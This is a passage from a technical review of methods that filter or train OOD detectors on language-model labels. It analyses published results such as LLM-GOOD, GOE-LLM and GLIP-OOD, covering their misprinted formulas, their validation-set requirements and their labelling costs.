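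With any of these methods, a person should check separate random samples of the kept acceptances and the kept rejections. If a sample of 100 kept rejections contains no errors, the error rate among all kept rejections is probably below 3%. Acceptances need a larger sample when OOD messages are rare. With the 99% accuracy in the example above, 100 kept acceptances would contain only one or two OOD messages, too few to show what kinds of messages the detector misses.

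### Discarding the doubtful cases

Filtering by confidence removes borderline cases first. It keeps rejections of soup recipes, to which the model assigns high confidence, and discards many decisions about boat loans. The kept decisions look more accurate partly because they are easier, so their accuracy is little guide to how the model handles borderline messages. If the developer trains a smaller classifier on them, the training data will contain few examples near the boundary that the classifier has to learn.

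In *Label-free Node Classification on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMS)*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to label linked documents and products, then trained a small classifier on the labels. The model gave its three best guesses for each item, with confidences that added up to 100. The researchers combined the results of several runs and used the model's own confidence scores to filter the labels.

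The labels varied greatly in quality between classes. In Wiki-CS, GPT-3.5 was right on all sampled articles about computational linguistics but on only 31% of those about distributed computing architecture. A filter that removed only low-confidence labels could therefore nearly empty the harder classes. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues also measured how removing an item would change the entropy of the labels, which is highest when all classes are equally common:

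Change of entropy = H(labels without the item) − H(all labels)

In a set of eight acceptances and two rejections, removing a rejection lowers the entropy by 0.22 bits, while removing an acceptance raises it by 0.04 bits. A filter meant to preserve diversity should therefore be less likely to remove a rejection. Chen and colleagues rank the items by confidence, change in entropy and closeness to the centre of a cluster of similar items, add the three ranks, and repeatedly remove the item with the lowest total. The printed formula favours keeping items whose removal would increase diversity, so its entropy term seems to be reversed, and anyone who reuses the formula should check the sign.

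The filter's benefit was modest and depended on how the researchers chose the items to label. When they chose varied items with a method called FeatProp, filtering raised the small classifier's accuracy on all six collections, by 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points. When they chose items at random and gave confident labels more weight in training, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.3. The filter combines three criteria, so these results do not isolate the effect of confidence.

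Choosing only easy items lowered accuracy far more. When Chen and colleagues labelled only the items closest to cluster centres, where GPT-3.5 tends to be most accurate, the small classifier's accuracy on a collection of Amazon products was 8%, compared with 70% when they labelled random items. On Cora it was 42% instead of 70%. They report that all the selected labels on PubMed belonged to one class, but this is hard to reconcile with the 74% accuracy in their results, since no single class makes up that much of PubMed.

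The prompt had no reject label, and the confidences had to add up to 100 across the known classes. An OOD document could therefore receive a high confidence only because one class fit it better than the others.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective Label-free Node Classification in Text-Attributed Graphs* (2024) revises some doubtful labels instead of discarding them. It identifies critical items partly by the entropy of their predictions, then refines their labels using a language model and a small classifier together. This could keep borderline cases that a plain filter would remove.

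### When an extra test helps

A confident label can still be wrong, so Li and Bertino (2025) add a second test in *LFreeDA*. Their neural network classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless. They keep a label only if its softmax probability is at least 0.95 and the program is not an outlier among others with the same label. The best of their outlier tests compares how densely other programs surround each program in the network's internal representation.

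On programs collected over several months of 2024, the two tests together raised label accuracy from 79.8% to 88.2% at 61% coverage. These averages imply that the filter kept about 67% of the right labels and 36% of the wrong ones. On a harder task with eight classes, about half of the labels were right before filtering. The confidence threshold raised this to 69% and the outlier test to 77%, but coverage fell to about 36%.

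Li and Bertino compare filters by the average of accuracy and coverage. Their best filter scores about 75% on the first task, but keeping every label would score 90%, because coverage would be 100%. This average can help in choosing between filters, but it should not be used to decide whether to filter.

No language model was involved, and every program belonged to one of the known classes. Li and Bertino expect that extending the method to classes outside the list would be difficult. An outlier test could still help check a language model's acceptances, since a boat loan request might stand out among messages labelled "make a transfer" even if the model was confident. It would be less suitable for rejections, because OOD messages have no common subject, so many correct rejections would look like outliers.

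### When filtering changes little

Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, found almost no benefit from discarding images with low-confidence predictions. They train an OOD image detector using an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images, and their method needs a predicted class for each image in the mixture. Dropping images whose predicted class had a softmax probability below 0.6 removed 16% of the mixture. With or without this step, the final detector accepted 0.01% of OOD images at the threshold where it accepted 95% of ID images.

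The result is weak evidence against filtering, because the detector had almost no errors to remove. The labels were also class names from an image classifier, which are all wrong for an OOD image. Removing the less confident names is quite different from removing doubtful decisions to accept or reject an image.

In another experiment in the same paper, Abbas and colleagues used low softmax confidence to pick out likely OOD images from the mixture, then trained the same kind of detector on them. With 100 kinds of object as ID and photographs of house numbers as OOD, this detector accepted 35% of OOD images as ID, compared with 0.16% when their own method picked the images. Confidence in a known class was a poor guide to which images were OOD, and the selection errors carried over to the detector trained on those images.

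*CARPRT* (2026) reports a similarly small effect for a vision-language model whose own labels help set the weight of each prompt. One confidence threshold apparently kept 15% to 60% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and another kept 77% to 98%. Average accuracy was 66.5% with the first threshold and 66.3% with the second. The difference may be small because the method averages over many labels and so tolerates errors in some of them.

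### The missing test on OOD labels

No published study appears to have tested a confidence filter directly on zero-shot OOD labels from a language model. Cook and Song come closest, because their data include the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150, but they do not report coverage or how accurate the kept rejections were.

Researchers who train on labels from a language model often don't discard any for low confidence. Xu and colleagues train their small filter on every label and give each the same weight. In their example prompt, the language model is told to return only a category or "none", so a developer who wanted to select labels by stated confidence would first have to add a request for a score.

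In *GLIP-OOD* (2025), a language model reads a small random sample of documents and invents a class name for each one it rejects as OOD. The method then labels other documents OOD if they resemble the invented names more than the known ones. A single wrong rejection can therefore affect many documents. If the model wrongly rejected a paper on neural networks and named its class "deep learning", other papers on neural networks might look OOD as well. A strict confidence threshold for rejections would be worth testing, because the method needs only a few good names and can discard most of the doubtful ones.

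## Training a smaller detector on labels from a language model

A developer can have a language model label a sample of inputs and then train a smaller detector on those labels. The smaller detector is fast, returns a score instead of a hard label, and can use information that the language model never received, but it can also learn the language model's mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from one research group, which published three such methods in March and April 2025.

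All three work on text-attributed graphs, which are collections of texts joined by links, such as scientific papers that cite one another. A graph neural network classifies each text using its neighbours as well as its own content. It starts with an embedding of each text, and each layer then combines that embedding with those of the linked texts, a step called message passing (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*). After two layers, a text's embedding reflects everything up to two links away. This helps if linked texts tend to share a class. For example, an ambiguous paper that cites ten papers on neural networks is probably about neural networks.

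### Screening texts before people label them

The March method from Xu and colleagues, LLM-GOOD, saves human labelling effort by screening out OOD texts first. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini labels 200 random texts with one of the K known classes or "none".
2. A small graph network learns these K+1 labels and predicts a label for every other text.
3. People label a random sample of the texts that this filter accepts.
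4. A second graph network learns the K known classes from the texts that people confirmed as ID. Its energy score then serves as the OOD score.

In their long prompt, the researchers ask GPT-4o mini for a confidence between 0 and 1, but they don't use it in any of these steps. When they trained the filter, they gave the "none" class a separate weight of 0.05 to 0.5, which presumably made the filter less likely to reject inputs. That weight did not depend on GPT-4o mini's confidence in each "none" label.

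The screening worked well. The table covers runs with ten human labels per known class. It shows the share of human-labelled texts that were ID and the final detector's AUROC, with its standard deviation over five runs. The last column gives the best result from seven methods that used the same number of human labels but no language model.

| Collection | Human labels | ID share, random texts | ID share, LLM-GOOD | AUROC, LLM-GOOD | AUROC, best other method |
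|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 46.5% | 67% | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| Citeseer | 30 | 54% | 90% | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| PubMed | 20 | 67% | 87% | 0.65 ± 0.17 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |
| Wiki-CS | 40 | 36.5% | 88.5% | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.04 |

On Wiki-CS, people found about 35 usable in-distribution texts among their 40, compared with about 15 in a random sample. Methods that pick the most uncertain texts for labelling did worse than random selection on all four collections, because out-of-distribution texts also look uncertain.

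The gains in detection are less certain. If the runs were independent, every gain in AUROC is less than twice its standard error, and on PubMed the spread between runs is more than twice the gain. LLM-GOOD still beat the best competitor on each of the four collections, so it probably helps a little. With half as many human labels, its lead shrank to 0.01 or less on Cora and Citeseer. Xu and colleagues do not report the spread for that test.

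On PubMed, GPT-4o mini's labels had an AUROC of 0.85 with the long prompt, compared with 0.65 for the detector it helped to train. Using GPT-4o mini to classify each paper directly would therefore have worked better. LLM-GOOD uses the language model only to choose which texts people label, and it never trains the final network on the rejected texts, so the network misses most of the information the language model could have provided about OOD papers.

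### How far model labels alone can go

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a developer could skip the human labels. They trained the final classifier on growing numbers of labels, using either the language model's labels or correct ones. More labels helped in both cases, but the results with model labels levelled off well below those with correct labels. Ten human labels per class nearly matched the best result with any number of model labels, and 20 per class (80 in total for a collection with four known classes) beat it.

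Systematic errors by the language model would explain this ceiling. Random errors tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but if the model puts nearly every paper on home heating in the wrong class, more labels will reinforce that mistake in the classifier. A more accurate labeller than GPT-4o mini would therefore probably raise the ceiling.

Model labels helped most when human labels were very scarce. On Cora, Xu and colleagues added 100 model labels to between one and three human labels per known class. The scores below are probably accuracy on the known classes, but Xu and colleagues do not name the measure.

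| Human labels per class | No language model | LLM-GOOD | LLM-GOOD plus 100 model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 46% | 78% |
| 2 | 43% | 62% | 81% |
| 3 | 49% | 75% | 82% |

The model labels added 32 points with one human label per class and 7 points with three. Someone who can label only a handful of texts should use both kinds of label, relying less on the model's as the number of human labels grows.

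### Rejected texts as outliers

GOE-LLM, which Xu and colleagues published in April, uses the texts that LLM-GOOD discards. GPT-4o mini again labels 200 random texts, and those it labels "none" become examples of outliers. A graph network trains on 20 correctly labelled texts per known class and also learns to give the outliers a high energy, a technique called outlier exposure.

The training loss adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

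L = L_class + λ · L_outlier

L_outlier = mean over ID texts of max(0, E − m_in)² + mean over outliers of max(0, m_out − E)²

E is the energy of a text, and m_in and m_out are margins, with m_in lower than m_out. The loss penalises ID texts whose energy is above m_in and outliers whose energy is below m_out. Suppose m_in is −7 and m_out is −3. An ID text with an energy of −5 then adds 2² = 4 to its sum, and so does an outlier with the same energy. An outlier with an energy of −2 adds nothing. λ weights this penalty and was 0.01 or 0.05 in the experiments.

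The paper prints the OOD score with its sign reversed. It defines the score as log Σ exp(zₖ), where the zₖ are the logits, and states that a larger value means a text is more likely to be OOD. But this quantity is the negative of the energy, so it is normally larger for ID inputs. In the image example from Liu and colleagues, who introduced the energy score, the ID image would score 11.19 and the OOD image 7.11, which is the wrong order. The printed loss would also work against ordinary training, which Wu and colleagues show tends to lower the energy of ID texts.

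This is almost certainly a misprint, and the experiments probably used the correct sign. The plain energy detector in the same paper has an AUROC of 0.86 on Cora, and reversing its score would give 0.14. Anyone implementing the method should use the version above, which follows Wu and colleagues. They should also be careful with the margins that Liu and colleagues list for their image experiments, which put m_in above m_out and would leave no gap between ID and OOD inputs. The two lists appear to be swapped.

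The table compares AUROCs. GNNSafe, Wu and colleagues' detector, computes each text's energy, then repeatedly mixes it with the average energy of the texts it links to. GOE-LLM evidently builds on GNNSafe, because its reported result on PubMed with no outliers is identical to GNNSafe's. The GNNSafe column is therefore the best baseline for judging what the outliers added.

| Collection | GNNSafe, no outliers | Best method without outliers | GOE-LLM | Best method with real OOD texts |
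|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.937 |
| Citeseer | 0.765 | 0.776 | 0.811 | 0.835 |
| PubMed | 0.595 | 0.663 | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Wiki-CS | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.917 |

On PubMed, GOE-LLM raised the AUROC from 0.66 for the best method without outliers to 0.90. This is a gain of 23.6 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms, although Xu and colleagues call it a relative improvement of over 23.5%. The gain is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The network's accuracy on the known classes fell slightly, from 89% to 86%.

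The gains elsewhere are much smaller, and on Wiki-CS and Cora they are less than twice their standard errors. On Wiki-CS, at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD articles, GOE-LLM wrongly rejects 77% of ID articles, compared with 73% for the plain energy detector and 42% for a detector trained with real OOD articles. The paper's description of GOE-LLM as comparable to training with real OOD texts is fair for most of the AUROCs but not for this result.

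The PubMed result also depends on the prompt. With the short prompt printed in the April paper, GPT-4o mini rejected only one of 200 PubMed papers in March. That rate would leave the method with almost no outliers. A developer who tries GOE-LLM should count the rejected texts before training on them.

Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier with K+1 classes directly on the rejected texts. It did about as well as GOE-LLM on three collections, but on Wiki-CS its AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.90 for GOE-LLM. Direct training may be more sensitive to wrong labels. The gap may also arise because the classifier's score is not smoothed over links, since the plain energy detector also scores 0.80 there without that smoothing.

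### Written outliers and invented class names

A variant of GOE-LLM uses GPT-4o mini to write artificial papers instead of labelling real ones. The prompt names an OOD class, and the model writes titles and abstracts that belong to it, so the developer must already know which classes are missing. On PubMed, two artificial papers raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.67, five raised it to 0.77, ten to 0.79 and 20 to 0.80, so most of the gain came from the first five. The rejected real papers gave a higher AUROC of 0.90, perhaps because they were more numerous or more typical of the collection.

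The group's other April method, *GLIP-OOD*, needs neither labelled texts nor training on the collection. GPT-4o mini generates the OOD class names from 80 or 120 random texts. GraphCLIP, a pretrained graph model, then compares each text, along with its neighbours, to sentences such as "This paper belongs to reinforcement learning". The OOD score is 1 minus the text's total normalised similarity to the known classes, so a text scores higher the more it resembles the generated classes.

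| Collection | Invented OOD names | Real OOD names | Best trained detector, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Citeseer | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Computer products | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Wiki-CS | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

These figures are AUROCs. The known classes for Cora and Wiki-CS differ from those in the GOE-LLM tests, so the results for those two collections are not comparable between the tables. Using the real OOD names instead of invented ones raised the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.15. With invented names, the method, which uses no labelled data, beat the trained detectors only on Citeseer.

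*GLIP-OOD* does not report how well the graph model does with the known names alone, so it is unclear how much the invented names helped. On Cora, a text encoder called E5 that received only the known names and no links scored 0.79, slightly better than the full method. Some of the prompts also restrict the topics the language model can suggest. The Cora prompt, for instance, restricts it to a broad topic related to machine learning, and a developer can set that restriction only with some idea of what the OOD texts are about.

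### Do the wrong labels help?

GPT-4o mini was right on only about 72% of balanced accept-or-reject decisions on Cora, but GOE-LLM still improved detection on that dataset. Xu and colleagues think this is because the ID texts that the language model wrongly rejects often lie near the boundary between ID and OOD, where they serve as "hard negatives", meaning outliers that are difficult to tell from ID texts.

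The experiments show that the method tolerates wrong labels, but they do not show that wrong labels are useful. The paper does not measure how far any text lies from the boundary or compare training with and without the wrongly rejected texts.

The explanation also has a logical problem, because a hard negative is normally a true OOD example that resembles ID ones. A wrongly rejected text is an ID example, so giving it a high energy teaches the detector to reject texts it should accept. If such texts lie near the boundary, training on them would tend to move the boundary into the known classes and cause more false rejections.

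A simpler explanation is that most of the rejected texts really were OOD and the rest did limited harm. In the March tests on 200 papers, 28 of GPT-4o mini's 112 rejections on Cora were wrong with the short prompt, as were 8 of its 73 on PubMed with the long one. If the April labels were similar, about a quarter of the rejected texts were mislabelled on Cora but only about a ninth on PubMed, where the method gained most. That fits this explanation, although PubMed also had the most room for improvement.

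The benchmarks include the true labels, so a direct test would be cheap. Researchers could train the same detector on three sets of outliers of equal size:

- the rejected texts as they are;
- the correctly rejected texts, with other true OOD texts in place of the wrong rejections;
- the correctly rejected texts, with random ID texts in place of the wrong rejections.

If wrong rejections are especially informative, the original set should do best. If the set of true OOD texts does best, the method succeeded despite harm from the wrong labels. Comparing the original set with the one containing random ID texts would show whether it matters which ID texts the model gets wrong. Researchers should also test the boundary claim itself, for example by comparing the energies of wrongly rejected texts with those of other ID texts in a detector trained without outliers.

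Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Both Topology and Text Matter* that GOE-LLM and GLIP-OOD risk adding noise to training by mislabelling ID texts. Their method, LG-Plug, groups similar texts into clusters and asks a language model about some of the texts nearest each cluster's centre. It looks for agreement on a category so that it doesn't rely on the label of any single text. They report that LG-Plug lowers the false rejection rate at 95% recall by at least 5% compared with earlier methods based on language models.

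Texts near the centre of a cluster are presumably more typical than borderline ones, so this result is some evidence against the idea that borderline mistakes make outliers useful. It is not decisive, because LG-Plug also changes how the system represents the texts. *LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) avoids borderline texts even more deliberately. Its language model picks a category "significantly different" from the known ones and writes texts for it, which the method then links at random to ID texts. These outliers are unlikely to be ID by mistake, but they may do little to help a detector recognise near-OOD inputs.

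### Real OOD labels in the validation sets

The claim in the GOE-LLM abstract that the method works "without using any real OOD nodes", where a node is a text in the graph, is true only of the training data. Xu and colleagues choose the weight λ on a validation set with ten ID texts per known class and an equal number of true OOD texts. They also stop training when the sum of AUROC and ID accuracy stops improving, and computing AUROC requires OOD labels.

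LLM-GOOD uses a validation set of the same size to choose the weight of the "none" class. On Cora, this set has 80 correctly labelled texts, while the method's budget for human labels is 40 or 20. The claimed reduction in labelling therefore leaves out the validation set, which accounts for most of the labels.

The comparisons between methods may still be fair, since the competing methods had validation sets too, but needing one is a problem for a developer who wants to reproduce the results. About half of the papers in Cora are OOD, so finding 40 of them takes only about 80 labels. If 5% of a collection were OOD, finding 40 would take about 800 labels. A developer who had 40 real OOD texts could also simply train on them, since 10 or 20 artificial ones produced most of the gain on PubMed.

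Both methods might work nearly as well with fixed settings, especially GOE-LLM, whose λ was chosen from only two values. The papers do not test this. A developer without OOD labels could also tune the settings on a known class temporarily removed from the list.

### What it would cost to label everything

Both methods have the language model label only 200 texts. Xu and colleagues justify this partly by the expense of labelling every text in a large graph, but the March 2025 prices they give make this reason hard to accept for the collections they used.

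| Model | Price for 200 Cora papers | Price for 19,717 papers at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $0.02 | $2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.03 | $3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $0.07 | $7 |
| GPT-4o | $0.50 | $49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $54 |
| GPT-4 | $3.70 | $365 |

The PubMed dataset has 19,717 papers, so GPT-4o mini could have labelled all of them for around $2. The 20 human labels in the PubMed experiment would cost about $7 if a person takes a minute per abstract and earns $20 an hour. Training a smaller detector would save more money if the labels came from GPT-4 or the collection had many millions of texts.

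*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $2 job of March 2025 would cost about 3 cents in December 2026. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and the rate for sorting documents could be quite different. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Even at the slowest of these rates, the job would cost about 27 cents.

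Even with cheaper labels, labelling every text may not be worthwhile. Xu and colleagues tested a version of LLM-GOOD in which GPT-4o mini screens every text. On all four collections, its AUROC was one to four points lower than the standard version's with ten human labels per class, but one to three points higher with five. Neither version was consistently better, so 200 labels were apparently enough to train the filter.

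The money for labelling would probably be better spent on a stronger model than on more labels from a weaker one. In March 2025, GPT-4o cost 25 times as much as GPT-4o mini, but 200 labels from it still cost only 50 cents. Systematic errors in the labels limit what a small detector can learn, so 200 labels from GPT-4o could well be more useful than 20,000 less accurate ones from GPT-4o mini.

Speed is a better reason than price to train a small detector. Rate limits kept Xu and colleagues from getting even 200 labels from DeepSeek-R1 in a reasonable time, whereas a two-layer graph network can score a whole collection at once. A trained detector can also use the links between items, and detectors that did so performed better than GPT-4o mini's own labels on every collection except PubMed.
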